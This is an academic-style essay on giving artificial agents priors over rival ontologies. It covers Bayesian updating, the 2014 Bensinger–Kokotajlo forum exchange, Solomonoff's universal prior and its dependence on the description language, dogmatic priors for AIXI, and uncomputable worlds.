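# Priors over ontologies and informally stated hypotheses in artificial agents

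## What it means to give an agent a prior over ontologies

A prior over ontologies is a set of starting probabilities that a learning agent assigns to rival accounts of what the world is made of. The idea draws on Bayesian epistemology, which studies how strongly to believe claims and how to revise those beliefs in light of evidence, and on ontology, the philosophical study of what kinds of things exist. Designers of artificial agents encounter it because a learning agent needs starting probabilities before it has observed anything, and it can assign them only to accounts it can represent. If the true account is not among these, no amount of observation will lead the agent to it unless the agent can expand the set of accounts it can represent.

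A designer might be able to give an agent a general readiness to consider new ontologies, instead of a list of particular ones. This possibility came up in February 2014 on LessWrong, a web forum for discussion of rationality and artificial intelligence. Rob Bensinger had remarked in a footnote to *Bridge Collapse* (2014) that a well-designed AI ought to be a physicalist, and Daniel Kokotajlo, later known for his forecasts of AI development, objected in the comments. Understanding their disagreement requires a little probability theory.

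### Hypotheses, priors and updates

A hypothesis is a claim about the world that may be true or false, and an agent's hypothesis space is the set of all hypotheses to which it can give any probability. The prior of a hypothesis is the probability the agent gives it before seeing some evidence, and the posterior is the probability the agent gives it after taking that evidence into account. The likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. In everyday speech "likelihood" means much the same as "probability", but here a very improbable hypothesis can have a high likelihood. For example, the hypothesis that a demon made a coin land in exactly the sequence observed is very improbable, but its likelihood is 1.

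The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* builds the subject on two norms. Under the first, an agent's probabilities for the possibilities under consideration must not be negative and must sum to 1. The second covers new evidence: the agent drops every possibility that the evidence contradicts to zero, then multiplies the remaining ones by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again. For a finite list of rival hypotheses H₁ to Hₙ and evidence E, Bayes' theorem gives the outcome:

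P(Hᵢ | E) = P(E | Hᵢ) · P(Hᵢ) / [P(E | H₁) · P(H₁) + … + P(E | Hₙ) · P(Hₙ)]

To update by Bayes' theorem, an agent multiplies each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood and divides by the sum of these products. The hypotheses must be mutually exclusive and together have probability 1, so an agent with a prior over ontologies treats its list of ontologies as complete.

Neither norm determines which priors to start from. Subjective Bayesians allow any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians also require priors to be free from bias, which they think requires, roughly, spreading probability evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to. But spreading probability evenly requires a list of possibilities, and for ontologies, most of the difficulty is in making that list.

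### Two accounts of a small world

Here, an ontology is an account of what kinds of things exist and what everything else is made of. In a learning system, it consists of the objects, types and relations that the system's model uses. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) uses the word similarly, for an agent's model of its environment. The paper is concerned with goals, which may no longer be well defined if a designer specifies them in terms of the entities in an agent's model and the agent then replaces that model. The question of belief comes first, because an agent has no reason to move its goals to a new ontology until it finds that ontology probable.

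A toy world shows how an agent might do that. The world has eight cells in a ring, and exactly one cell is bright at each tick of a clock. On one account, called Flashes, the world is made of momentary, unconnected flashes. At each tick, a flash occurs in one of the eight cells, with probability 1/8 for each cell. On the other account, called Particle, the world is made of a single lasting particle, and for a cell to be bright is just for the particle to be there. The particle may start in any cell, and at each tick it moves to one of the two neighbouring cells, each with probability 1/2.

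Suppose the agent starts with 0.9 on Flashes and 0.1 on Particle. The first bright cell makes no difference, since every cell had probability 1/8 under both accounts. Then the brightness moves to a neighbouring cell, which had probability 1/8 under Flashes and 1/2 under Particle. The agent multiplies 0.9 by 1/8 to get 0.1125, and 0.1 by 1/2 to get 0.05, then divides each by their sum. Particle now has probability of about 0.31. A second move to a neighbour raises it to 0.64, and a third to about 0.88. Each such move multiplies the odds in favour of Particle by four. A single jump across the ring would permanently reduce Particle's probability to zero, because that observation is impossible under Particle.

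The agent could do these calculations only because both accounts are formalised. A formalised hypothesis is written in a language with exact rules, such as a program or a logical sentence, so its predictions are fixed. Either account of the ring could be written in a few lines of code. "The world is made of mind" has not yet been formalised. People understand it well enough to argue about it, but nobody can work out from the sentence how probable it makes the next bright cell, and the agent can't apply Bayes' theorem without that likelihood.

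An ontology is also usually broader than a single hypothesis. The particle might step clockwise 60% of the time, or 90%, or it might sometimes stay where it is. Each variant is a separate hypothesis, and "the world is made of a particle" is true under all of them, so the ontology's prior is the sum of the priors of every hypothesis that uses it. A designer who wants to give the particle ontology a reasonable prior can adjust one number or thousands, and may well have set the total without thinking about it.

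### A low prior, a prior of zero, and no prior at all

People who say that an agent "rules out" an ontology may mean different things. If the prior on Particle in the ring example is lowered to one in a million, ten moves to a neighbour multiply the odds by 4¹⁰, a little over a million, and the agent then considers Particle slightly more likely than not. When evidence is this plentiful, a low prior only delays the point at which the agent comes to favour an ontology.

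An agent that gives a hypothesis a prior of exactly zero will never come to believe it by updating on evidence, because zero times any likelihood is zero. Evidence that the hypothesis predicted and that was otherwise unexpected should raise its probability sharply, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this holds only if the probability was not zero to begin with.

An agent might be unable to express Particle. Suppose each of its hypotheses consists of eight fixed frequencies, one for each cell, and treats each tick as independent of the last. These hypotheses include Flashes, in which all eight frequencies equal 1/8, but not Particle, in which the next bright cell depends on the present one. After a year of observing steps from neighbour to neighbour, the agent will be very confident that each frequency is about 1/8. Its running score will not reveal the error. Flashes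 gives every observation probability 1/8, so the year's data are exactly as improbable as the agent's favoured hypothesis implied they would be. To find the error, somebody would have to look for a pattern that none of the agent's hypotheses describes.

From outside, an agent that gives the particle zero prior probability and an agent that lacks the concept behave alike, since neither ever comes to believe in the particle, but they respond differently when somebody mentions it. Economists have studied this difference under the name of unawareness. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) considers a principal, such as an employer, who deals with somebody whose type she does not know and is asked whether she has considered a certain type. If she had given that type probability zero, she was already certain that it was not the true one, and a question alone gives her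 no reason to change her beliefs. If she had never thought of it, she learns from the question that she overlooked something, and she may reassess all her probabilities.

The engineer of the ring agent is in a similar position. Adding Particle to the hypothesis space at probability zero would be pointless, so the engineer has to give it a positive probability and take that amount from the old hypotheses, whose probabilities already sum to 1.

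Some Bayesians, including de Finetti, have defended a looser rule that lets an agent have no probability for a claim, provided that one could be added coherently without changing the agent's existing probabilities. This describes fairly well how most people treat idealism, the view that reality is fundamentally mental, since they can state the claim but have never assigned it a probability. However, if the hypotheses an agent already considers together have probability 1, the rule requires any new hypothesis that contradicts them all to have probability 0.

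*How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?* (2012) reports a theorem that Dekel and colleagues published in 1998 about the standard model of what an agent knows. The model has a set Ω of states of the world, and in each state ω the agent considers some set of states P(ω) possible. The agent knows an event E if E holds in every state in P(ω). Dekel and colleagues showed that a standard model cannot accommodate, in any non-trivial way, an operator that picks out the states in which the agent is unaware of a given event. Part of the difficulty is that P(ω) always lies inside Ω, so the agent always knows whatever holds in every state, including "either there is a particle or there is not". It is hard to say that an agent that knows this has never thought of particles. The person who designs a hypothesis space therefore has to consider what it leaves out, because the probabilities assigned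 within the space do not show this.

### The exchange of February 2014

Bensinger's post was about a hypothesis that many idealised agents cannot express, namely that they are part of the world. He imagined a program, Alice, that trades bits with another program, Everett, which represents the rest of the world. Alice starts with four hypotheses at 25% each: Everett always sends 0, always sends 1, echoes the bit it receives, or sends the opposite bit. Alice sends a 1 and receives a 1, which leaves "always 1" and "echoes" at 50% each. This update is correct, but these hypotheses, and any others of the same form, concern only which bits Everett will send, so none of them can describe Everett rewriting Alice's memory or crushing Alice.

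Bensinger wanted agents whose hypotheses describe whole worlds that contain the agent, but he did not want them to take every such hypothesis seriously. TALE-SPIN, a story-writing program from 1976, had a rule that treated gravity as a character who moves other characters. When an ant fell into a river, the program inferred that gravity must be in the river too, and concluded that gravity drowned because it had no friends to rescue it. Bensinger thought an agent might not need to give that idea a probability of zero, but should at least neglect it by default.

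He wrote in a footnote that, since the world is made of physics, the AI people want in practice is a physicalist, rather than one that takes everything to be made of monads, abstract objects or "morality fluid". (Monads are the partless, mind-like units that Leibniz thought made up reality.) Kokotajlo replied that nobody yet knows that the world is made of physics. He thought it would be a mistake to hard-code an ontology of wave-particles, because things might turn out to be made of strings or branes, and he saw no reason to rule out other possibilities either.

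Bensinger took this seriously and restated it. Known physics might approximate a mathematical structure that looks nothing like it, or the world might be uncomputable while the AI could frame only computable hypotheses. He pointed out that designers at the turn of the twentieth century might have thought it safe to build atoms into an AI's ontology. Kokotajlo found even this too weak. The world might be a simulation run in a universe whose rules bear no resemblance to modern physics, and an AI that could consider only "physical" theories would then be at a disadvantage.

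Kokotajlo and Bensinger agreed on more than their opening comments suggest. Both expected the truth to look reasonably similar to contemporary physics, and Kokotajlo granted that an AI which excluded everything else would probably do all right. Bensinger denied that by "physicalist" he meant an agent that assigns zero probability to the alternatives. In principle, an agent could assign vanishingly small priors to the weirder ideas without coming to harm. They disagreed about whether anybody would be able to write those priors down.

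Bensinger suspected that it would be too difficult and too slow to formalise "monad" and "morality fluid" and then give the results sensible priors. Kokotajlo thought monads would be fairly straightforward to formalise, and ideas, in the idealist's sense, harder. But he thought designers didn't need to formalise many ontologies and have the AI choose among them. They need only formalise "a general open-mindedness towards considering different ontologies", which he admitted might be difficult but which seemed doable to him. He did not describe what the finished formalism would look like. It might be a rule that assigns a number to any ontology presented to the agent, or a tendency to invent new ontologies and try them out, and designers would have to build these in rather different ways.

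He was optimistic mainly because humans manage it, and he argued that an AI should be able to consider any hypothesis that intelligent people can. He expected the AI to see quickly that most such hypotheses are silly or even self-contradictory, but thought it should give each one an honest try before dismissing it. This reflected his view that designers should not build an AI more limited than themselves, and he asked Bensinger whether he would want to be incapable of considering idealism.

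Bensinger doubted that anyone could formalise such open-mindedness, or do so in a form that humans could vet. Someone has to at least decide what counts as an ontology and declare everything else nonsensical. As a test, he offered Chomsky's "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the claim that the world is made of partless fundamental ideas. He doubted that any strongly principled method would find the first meaningless and the second meaningful.

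Kokotajlo answered that designers need only pick out hypotheses about the lowest level of description of the world, not draw a boundary around ontologies, and that whether a hypothesis is about that level is part of its content. In the ring, for example, Particle includes the claim that there is nothing beneath the particle, while "Cell three is bright more often than cell five" includes no such claim. Designers would then only have to tell hypotheses from other things, which did not seem too difficult to him.

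They tried this on the phrase "morality fluid." Kokotajlo had at first declined to compare it with idealism because Bensinger had presumably made the phrase up and given it no meaning. Monads and ideas are discussed in large literatures, but a new term has to be defined by whoever introduces it. Bensinger then proposed that the world is made of morality if physics reduces to some structure isomorphic to the machinery people call morality, so that, for instance, the mathematical properties of human fairness explain those of dark energy or quantum gravity. This might be true if a simulator designed human moral intuitions and then built a universe out of the same patterns. Kokotajlo thought this implausible, and less plausible than idealism, which at least takes consciousness seriously, but he accepted that an AI should be able to consider it. Within two comments, a meaningless phrase had become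 a hypothesis they could discuss, though it was still stated in ordinary words and neither man assigned it a probability.

Bensinger explained his concern about vetting most fully in his replies to another commenter, glomerulus, who had argued that evidence can correct a prior set slightly too high but never a prior of zero. Bensinger answered that it is harder to build a self-correcting epistemology than to have one. People have to judge whether a prior is any good before they deploy the system that uses it, and this becomes harder as the thoughts the prior allows become more bizarre. An AI's hypothesis space might therefore have to be narrower than a human's in some respects, even if it is wider in others. He mentioned weighting hypotheses by the length of the shortest program that produces them, which is simple enough to check but works only for computable hypotheses.

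The thread ended without an answer to Kokotajlo's question about idealism. It also left open whether an artificial agent can have the general disposition he described, as people seem to. If one can, someone still has to work out how to encode it, whether as a prior, a procedure for generating hypotheses, or a habit instilled by training. It is also unclear what probability an agent should assign to a claim such as "the world is made of morality" when the claim has been stated only in words.

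## The universal prior and its dependence on a description language

Bensinger mentioned weighting each hypothesis by the length of the shortest program that produces it. This is the best-developed attempt at a prior that covers every computable ontology. Ray Solomonoff published it in 1964 as a general method for predicting sequences. A designer who adopts it picks a programming language instead of listing ontologies and giving each one a probability. That choice determines the prior for everything a program can describe. Critics doubt that the prior should depend so heavily on the choice of language.

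### From random programs to a prior

Solomonoff treated everything an agent observes as one long string of bits. In the ring world, three bits are enough to name the bright cell, so a thousand ticks make a string of 3,000 bits. The agent's task is to predict how the string continues.

The prior needs a reference machine, a universal computer whose language determines how long each program is. The machine reads its program bit by bit from one tape and writes its output on another, and it cannot erase what it has written. It is universal because, for any other machine T of this kind, there is a string ⟨T⟩ that makes the reference machine process the rest of its input exactly as T would. The string ⟨T⟩ acts as an interpreter for T's language.

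Now fill the input tape with coin flips. The flips begin with a particular program of ℓ bits with probability 2^−ℓ, so a 10-bit program has a chance of about one in a thousand and a 30-bit program about one in a billion. The universal prior of a string x is the probability that the machine's output begins with x:

M(x) = sum of 2^−ℓ(p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

The sum counts only minimal programs, those that stop as soon as they have fixed x, because otherwise it would count the same coin flips twice.

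Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* contrasts generating a program by coin flips with generating the history itself that way. If coin flips produced the history, past observations would be no guide to future ones. When they produce the program, regular histories are much more probable than irregular ones, because a short program can print a million 1s, whereas most strings of a million bits have no program much shorter than themselves.

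The machine is deterministic, but its input can supply the chance events in a hypothesis. Let ⟨Flashes⟩ be the code for a machine that reads three new input bits at every tick to choose the bright cell. Let ⟨Particle⟩ be the code for a machine that reads three bits to place the particle and then one bit per tick to choose the direction of its step. To reproduce a thousand ticks in which the bright cell moves only between neighbours, the reference machine must read 3,000 bits after ⟨Flashes⟩ but only 1,002 after ⟨Particle⟩. Particle saves two bits per step, which multiplies its relative weight by four, the same factor by which each step raised its odds under Bayes' theorem.

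The prior can therefore also be written as a weighted average of probabilistic hypotheses:

ξ(x) = sum of 2^−K(ν) · ν(x) over all hypotheses ν in the class

Here ν(x) is the probability that hypothesis ν assigns to x, and K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, the length of the shortest program for it. The class contains every probability distribution that a program can compute and some that it can only approximate from below. Hutter (2007) explains in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* that M and ξ agree up to a constant factor. He describes the weights as a compromise between Epicurus, who advised keeping every explanation that fits the data, and Occam, who preferred the simplest.

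Some preference for shorter programs is unavoidable. If an agent gives positive probability to infinitely many programs, at most a million of them can have a probability of one in a million or more, so all programs beyond some length must be very improbable. But the agent could still prefer longer programs up to any finite length. The rule that each extra bit halves a program's weight comes from choosing the bits by coin flips.

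### The bound on prediction errors

The main results about the universal prior rest on a property called dominance. Since ξ(x) is a sum of terms that are never negative, it is at least as large as any one of them:

ξ(x) ≥ 2^−K(μ) · μ(x) for every string x and every hypothesis μ in the class

*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) gives the equivalent result for machines, which is that M(x) is at least 2^(−length of ⟨T⟩) times the probability that T outputs x when fed coin flips.

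Dominance is enough to limit the agent's errors. Suppose the true sequence is deterministic and its shortest program has 100 bits. The probability that ξ gives to the first n bits is the product of the probabilities it gave to each bit in turn, and by dominance this product is at least 2^−100 for every n. Each time the agent gives the true next bit a probability of one half or less, the product at least halves, so this can happen at most 100 times.

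For a true distribution μ that involves chance, Hutter measures the error at each step by the squared Hellinger distance between the agent's predictive probabilities and the true ones. This is the sum, over all possible next symbols, of the squared difference between the square roots of the two probabilities. He shows that the expected total error over an infinite future is at most K(μ) · ln 2, or about 0.69 times the complexity of μ. No other prior that a short program can compute improves on this by more than a constant.

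The bound does not show when the errors will occur, and it can be very loose. In one of Hutter's examples, an agent repeatedly sees the same picture, which takes about a million bits to describe. The bound on total errors allows roughly a million, although anybody would expect the same picture after seeing it a few times. Hutter cites a tighter bound on the errors that remain after the agent has seen some data. This bound depends on how much information about the source is missing from those data, and after the first picture it allows only a few more errors.

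### Ontologies as programs

An ontology formalised well enough to yield predictions corresponds to one or more programs and therefore already has a positive prior, unless it describes a world that no program can compute. This is true of strings and branes, of a universe whose inhabitants simulate ours, and of monads if Kokotajlo was right that they are fairly easy to formalise. Deciding what counts as an ontology was one of Bensinger's difficulties, but the universal prior doesn't require it because the sum runs over all programs, whatever they are about. An informal claim such as "the world is made of mind" gets weight only through the programs that spell it out.

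An agent generally needs one bit of evidence to offset each extra bit in the length of an ontology's shortest program. If the shortest programs for two ontologies differ by 20 bits, the prior odds are 2²⁰ to 1, or about a million to one, in favour of the ontology with the shorter program. Each observation that is twice as probable under the other ontology halves these odds, so 20 such observations make the two equally probable, and ten more put the other ontology ahead by about a thousand to one.

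At eight bits per character, twenty bits is only two and a half characters of code, and an extra line of 40 characters would add 320 bits. The longer ontology would then start at odds of about 10⁹⁶ to 1 against, but 320 observations of the same kind would still bring the odds to even.

Under the universal prior, evidence can also confirm sweeping claims such as "everything is made of particles", which is difficult under more conventional priors. Hutter's example is the hypothesis that all ravens are black. A common approach spreads probability evenly over the fraction of ravens that are black, from 0 to 1. After n ravens, all black, the probability that the next k will be black too is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). After a thousand black ravens, the chance that the next thousand are all black is therefore only about one half. For an infinite population, the probability that every raven is black stays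 at zero however many black ravens are observed, because a continuous distribution gives no probability to any single point. The universal prior gives positive weight to "the fraction is exactly 1" because a short program can specify it, so observing black ravens can confirm it.

A uniform prior also depends on how the possibilities are divided. If an ornithologist classifies ravens as black, white or coloured instead of black or non-black, the expected fraction of black ravens under a uniform prior over the possible mixtures falls from a half to a third. Hutter shows that such simple regroupings change the universal prior by no more than a constant factor. This gives the universal prior an advantage for ontologies, because nobody knows whether to count "monads" as one possibility or several.

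Hutter's most direct argument here concerns new theories. Astronomers had measured the slow shift in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein found general relativity, which explains it. A Bayesian who learns of the theory after the evidence has to give it a prior, and it is unclear what that should be. One suggestion is to use the probability the Bayesian would have given it if nobody had known about Mercury's shift, but this requires imagining a different history of science. Hutter gives a theory H the prior 2^−K(H), regardless of whether anybody has thought of H or already knows the evidence. If somebody tailors a theory to the data, its program has to contain the data, so the program is long and the theory's prior is low. Other hypotheses keep their probability when somebody proposes a new theory, because the sum included that theory from the start. The engineer of the ring agent, by contrast,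 had to take Particle's probability from the other hypotheses.

This solves the problem for an agent that has the whole sum available, which no real agent does. A real agent can still use a program written for a new theory to bound the theory's weight from below, because K(H) is at most the length of that program. But it also needs the weights of the rival theories, whose shortest programs may be unknown.

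### Programs that make the same predictions

All these guarantees concern predictions. On a third account of the ring, called Dreamer, a mind imagines one bright cell at each tick, always a neighbour of the previous one. Dreamer and Particle give every sequence the same probability, so no observation changes the odds between them. They might even have the same program, apart from the variable names. In the mixture ξ they are arguably one hypothesis, since each ν is a distribution over observations and their distributions are identical.

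The comments under Lang's introduction give a small example of the same thing, using two hypotheses and a third that is an equal blend of them. An agent that gives each of the three a weight of 1/3 makes exactly the same predictions as one that gives the first two 1/2 each and ignores the blend. An agent's predictions, even perfect ones, therefore would not show which weights it had.

When two accounts predict the same observations but their shortest programs differ in length, the prior favours the account with the shorter program, and no evidence can change that preference. For example, a program might run very simple laws until creatures evolve and simulate our physics, then print what an observer in the simulation sees. If this program were shorter than one that runs our physics directly, the agent would always favour the simulation, which also leaves the prior open to manipulation. The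 agent would predict well in either case. But a designer who wants it to reach the right view about what exists, as Bensinger and Kokotajlo did, has to trust that accounts with shorter programs are more often true, even when evidence cannot distinguish between them.

### What the invariance theorem leaves open

How long a program is depends on the language in which somebody writes it. Defenders of the universal prior reply with the invariance theorem, which *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) states for hypotheses. For any two universal machines U and U′ there is a constant c such that

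|K_U(ν) − K_U′(ν)| ≤ c for every hypothesis ν

The proof is that U can run any program for U′ if an interpreter for U′ comes before it. The interpreter has a fixed length, so it adds the same number of bits to every program. The same argument works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

The constant c does not depend on the hypothesis or the amount of data, but it can be large. Switching machines can change each hypothesis's complexity by up to c bits in either direction, so the gap between two hypotheses can change by up to 2c. If c is 20, an ontology that is 20 bits shorter than its rival on one machine may be 20 bits longer on another. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* shows that switching machines can multiply a hypothesis's weight by up to 4^c. That factor is about a trillion for c = 20, and about 10⁶⁰² for an interpreter of 1,000 bits, the length of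 a short sentence of text.

Pruss (2026), in *Algorithmic priors and human nature*, imagines a language in which fairies have brief descriptions and everything else has very long ones. An agent whose prior uses this language starts with a very high probability for fairies. If the language is universal, the invariance theorem still applies and limits the fairies' advantage to a fixed number of bits, which enough evidence against fairies will overcome. But if the fairies move every object exactly as physics predicts, no evidence bears on whether they exist, and their advantage is permanent.

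Pruss's other example is closer to the disagreement between Bensinger and Kokotajlo. Thomas Kuhn distinguished ordinary science, which works within an accepted framework, from revolutionary science, which replaces it. Pruss thinks that during ordinary science it is reasonable to measure simplicity in the existing scientific language. This measure fails in a revolution, because the old language either can't describe the new theory or describes it so clumsily that the theory looks much less plausible than it is. Much of a revolution consists of creating a language in which the world is simpler to describe, and arguing that this language is closer to how nature is really divided.

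On a universal machine, a program can always define the new vocabulary in terms of the old, so the only remaining problem is clumsiness, which makes the program longer and lowers its prior. Suppose the language of Bensinger's designers at the turn of the twentieth century had built-in commands for atoms, and a program for quantum fields needed 5,000 extra bits to build fields out of those commands. The agent would give the better theory a positive prior, but would need 5,000 bits of evidence to make up for its designers' vocabulary.

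Pruss argues against defining the right language as the one that divides nature correctly, even if nobody knows it yet. Finding that language is one of the main purposes of inquiry, so if rational priors had to reflect it from the start, people would be obliged to have finished much of the inquiry before beginning it. I think this objection is especially hard to answer for a prior over ontologies, because choosing the basic commands already means choosing which things are simple.

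### Convergence and computability

The usual defence is that evidence eventually makes the choice of machine irrelevant. Any two universal machines can interpret each other's programs, so their universal priors stay within constant factors of each other on every string, as *Realism about the external world* (2026) notes, and neither prior rules out anything the other allows. A 1962 theorem by Blackwell and Dubins then implies that two agents with such priors who see the same growing body of data will almost surely come to agree, with their largest disagreement about any future event shrinking towards zero. *Realism about the external world* builds this into its theory by counting as predictions only those that hold for every choice of universal machine. For example, as a run of 1s grows longer, the probability of another 1 approaches 100%.

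However, *Solomonoff induction* (2026) warns that showing two universal priors agree up to constant factors is "a long way from saying" that they make the same predictions. After any given number of green emeralds, the prior for some universal machine still favours blue for the next one, because "green until now, blue afterwards" has a shorter program on that machine than "always green". Hutter accepts that predictions can be arbitrary when the data are shorter than typical interpreters. He proposes first giving the agent all of our scientific knowledge, either at the start of its observations or as a separate input that programs can consult. The data are then long, so the predictions from different reasonable machines should differ much less.

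This remedy is only partly effective for ontologies. Observations that rival ontologies explain equally well do not change the odds between them, however many there are. Programs that can consult a library also become shorter when the library defines their terms, so physics textbooks would shorten descriptions of particles, and the works of Leibniz would do the same for monads. The designer's choice of books would therefore still influence the prior over ontologies.

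No algorithm can compute the universal prior, and the usual answer to this problem also conflicts with the defence by convergence. Proving that a 100-bit program is the shortest for some string requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of these may still be running without having printed anything, and no general method can tell whether they ever will. Defenders answer that an agent can approximate the prior, for instance by searching for programs for a limited time and using the shortest it finds. Solomonoff similarly called his prior a "gold standard", meaning a target for practical systems.

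Approximations to the universal prior need not converge with one another. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 how to construct, for any computable prior, a computable sequence that the prior fails to predict. The sequence starts with 0, and each later bit is the opposite of the one the prior predicts. The prior never gives any of these later bits a probability above one half, so it gives the whole sequence probability zero, although a program generates it. Two approximations, perhaps based on different machines, can fail on different sequences, and each may allow what the other rules out. The theorem of Blackwell and Dubins then no longer guarantees agreement. Nielsen and Stewart proved in 2018 that in such a case at least one of the priors must give positive probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as they see the same evidence.

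A defender of the universal prior must therefore choose between the exact prior, which has the convergence results but cannot be computed, and approximations that can be computed but lose the guarantee that the choice of language will stop mattering. Admitting only approximations that rule out the same sequences would mean assuming that certain computable worlds are impossible, which is the kind of assumption the universal prior was meant to avoid. The defender could instead say that the agent's real prior is the exact one and that the approximations are only tools for calculating it, but it is doubtful that a physical agent can have a prior that it could never compute or act on.

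This argument implies that designers have to examine the approximation itself. A time limit on the search, for example, favours ontologies whose programs run quickly. An ontology that builds the world from very small parts may have a short program that takes too long to run, and the agent would then leave it out despite its simplicity. The argument does not show that any two approximations will disagree forever, and agents built on similar machines might agree about everything their designers care about.

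### Agents that act on the prior

Convergence results for prediction assume that the agent's actions do not affect the data, but an agent that chooses its actions influences much of the evidence it sees. AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter defined in 2000, has a universal prior over computable environments and takes the actions with the highest expected reward, giving less weight to later rewards. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) found that no invariance theorem can hold for AIXI.

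Their constructions rely on the fact that any universal prior remains universal if we scale it down and give the freed probability to one favoured computable environment, because every environment still has a positive weight. Universality therefore guarantees that an agent excludes no computable environment, but it does not limit how much the agent favours any one hypothesis.

Leike and Hutter use this to build what they call a dogmatic prior. They start with any computable policy, such as always pressing the left button. The favoured environment behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a threshold of 0.01, this environment has about 99% of the probability and the ordinary mixture about 1%. An agent that departs can expect a reward of slightly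 less than 0.01 at best, so it follows the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. While it does, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so their weights never change and the agent never learns that departing would not end its rewards.

In the ring, Particle and Dreamer were equivalent whatever happened. Here the two hypotheses make very different predictions, and the agent could distinguish them by pressing the other button once, but its prior stops it from doing so. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and has a dogmatic prior for a policy that gets every third bit right. The agent will keep to that policy and do worse than one that guesses at random.

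Leike and Hutter also construct an indifference prior for an agent with a finite lifetime. On the machine that defines it, a string of random bits scrambles the agent's actions before they affect anything, so all policies look equally good. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a Gödel prior, which prevents a computable variant of AIXI from acting at all. These examples are artificial, and Leike and Hutter call the machines behind the indifference and dogmatic priors unnatural. Still, the examples show that a universal prior does not guarantee that an agent will investigate the alternatives in its hypothesis space.

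One remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. Leike and Hutter point to BayesExp, an agent defined by Tor Lattimore, whose average performance approaches the best possible whichever machine defines its prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if it were true. But BayesExp has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous, and an agent can meet this standard of average performance by walking into a trap where there is nothing left to learn. Testing every ontology by acting on it would therefore be reckless for an agent in the real world.

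### The search for a natural language

If the choice of machine matters this much, a designer would like a principled way to make it. Markus Müller looked for one by modeling a process in which universal machines simulate one another, with probabilities that depend on the length of the interpreter. He wanted to find a stable distribution over machines that this process would settle into, but Leike and Hutter report that no such distribution exists.

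Another suggestion is to accept only machines that have short interpreters to and from some standard machine. This still requires choosing the standard machine, and it can still admit machines that produce dogmatic priors. For a dogmatic prior with a threshold of 0.01, Leike and Hutter's formula gives a length of at most seven bits for the interpreter that runs the good machine on the bad one. The interpreter in the other direction mainly has to describe the good machine and the enforced policy, so it is also short if the policy is simple.

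Averaging over machines does not remove the dependence on a description language either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) puts a prior over universal machines and finds that this yields the same class of priors as choosing single machines. If some group of machines is especially good for induction, a designer still needs a reason to favour it. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everybody agree on one minimal machine as a Schelling point, an option that people settle on because it stands out. Each person could then supply interpreters for their preferred languages, along with shared knowledge, as a separate input. This would make results comparable and keep the hidden constants small, but agreeing on a machine would not make the hypotheses that are simple on it any more likely to be true.

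A designer could also avoid description languages and ask a person what observations would surprise them. In *Testing for Priors*, Lopez-Wild develops a method in which a person specifies a procedure that lists ever longer sequences they would find odd, such as strictly alternating heads and tails. He proves that there is always a computable prior that treats the listed sequences as atypical. People can probably answer questions about coin flips more reliably than about programming languages. However, their answers concern only observations, so they can't distinguish Particle from Dreamer, and a person who has never considered an ontology may not know what would be surprising under it.

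Pruss himself proposes using a language that suits human beings as communicators. He admits that this is anthropocentric and thinks human epistemology should be. To explain why such a language would tend to lead to the truth, he suggests that human nature may require some trust in itself, and that this trust is justified if a good God who loves the truth created us. Without the theology, the explanation rests on the trust alone, which is close to what it was meant to justify.

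The proposal would make an artificial agent's hypotheses easier for people to read, which would help with the vetting that worried Bensinger. Ideas that people find easy to discuss would also start with reasonable priors, as Kokotajlo wanted. But human languages developed for talking about people and their purposes. They have short words for minds, spirits and fairies, while describing a quantum field takes many more words.

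## Uncomputable worlds and worlds that contain the agent

Changing the description language makes some computable hypotheses simpler and others more complex, but it can't add a hypothesis that no program expresses. Two such hypotheses came up in the exchange of February 2014: that the world is uncomputable, and that the agent is part of the world. These overlap for AIXI, because AIXI is uncomputable and so is any world that contains an AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that an AIXI therefore can't consider the possibility that its environment contains another one.

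### A sequence the universal prior cannot learn

Putnam's recipe for defeating a computable prior also works on the universal prior M. After each string x of past bits, compare M(x0) with M(x1), and let the next bit be the one with the lower probability, or 0 if they are equal. M(x0) and M(x1) add up to at most M(x), so the lower of them is at most half of M(x). Each new bit therefore at least halves the probability of the sequence so far:

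M(x₁…xₙ) ≤ 2^−n

If a 100-bit program could print the whole sequence, dominance would keep the probability from ever falling below 2^−100, but the inequality puts it below that at the 101st bit. The same argument applies to programs of any length, so no program can print the sequence, even though it can be defined in one sentence.

This sequence looks like coin flips to an agent with the universal prior. The fair-coin hypothesis gives the first n bits a probability of exactly 2^−n, which is at least as much as M gives them, so the evidence never lowers the hypothesis's probability by more than a constant factor. No other program would predict the sequence much better. By dominance, a predictor whose program has K bits can give the sequence at most about 2^K times the probability that M gives it, so even over an infinite future its total log loss is at most about K bits lower than that of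 random guessing.

Wei Dai argued in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* (2012) that a better prior would have gaps of the same kind. He imagined an agent that considers every hypothesis some powerful logic can describe, and an alien who claims to own a device that gives the truth value of any statement in that logic. Alfred Tarski proved that a sufficiently strong logic can't define truth for its own statements. The agent therefore can't describe the device and gives the claim probability zero, whereas a person would give it a small positive probability.

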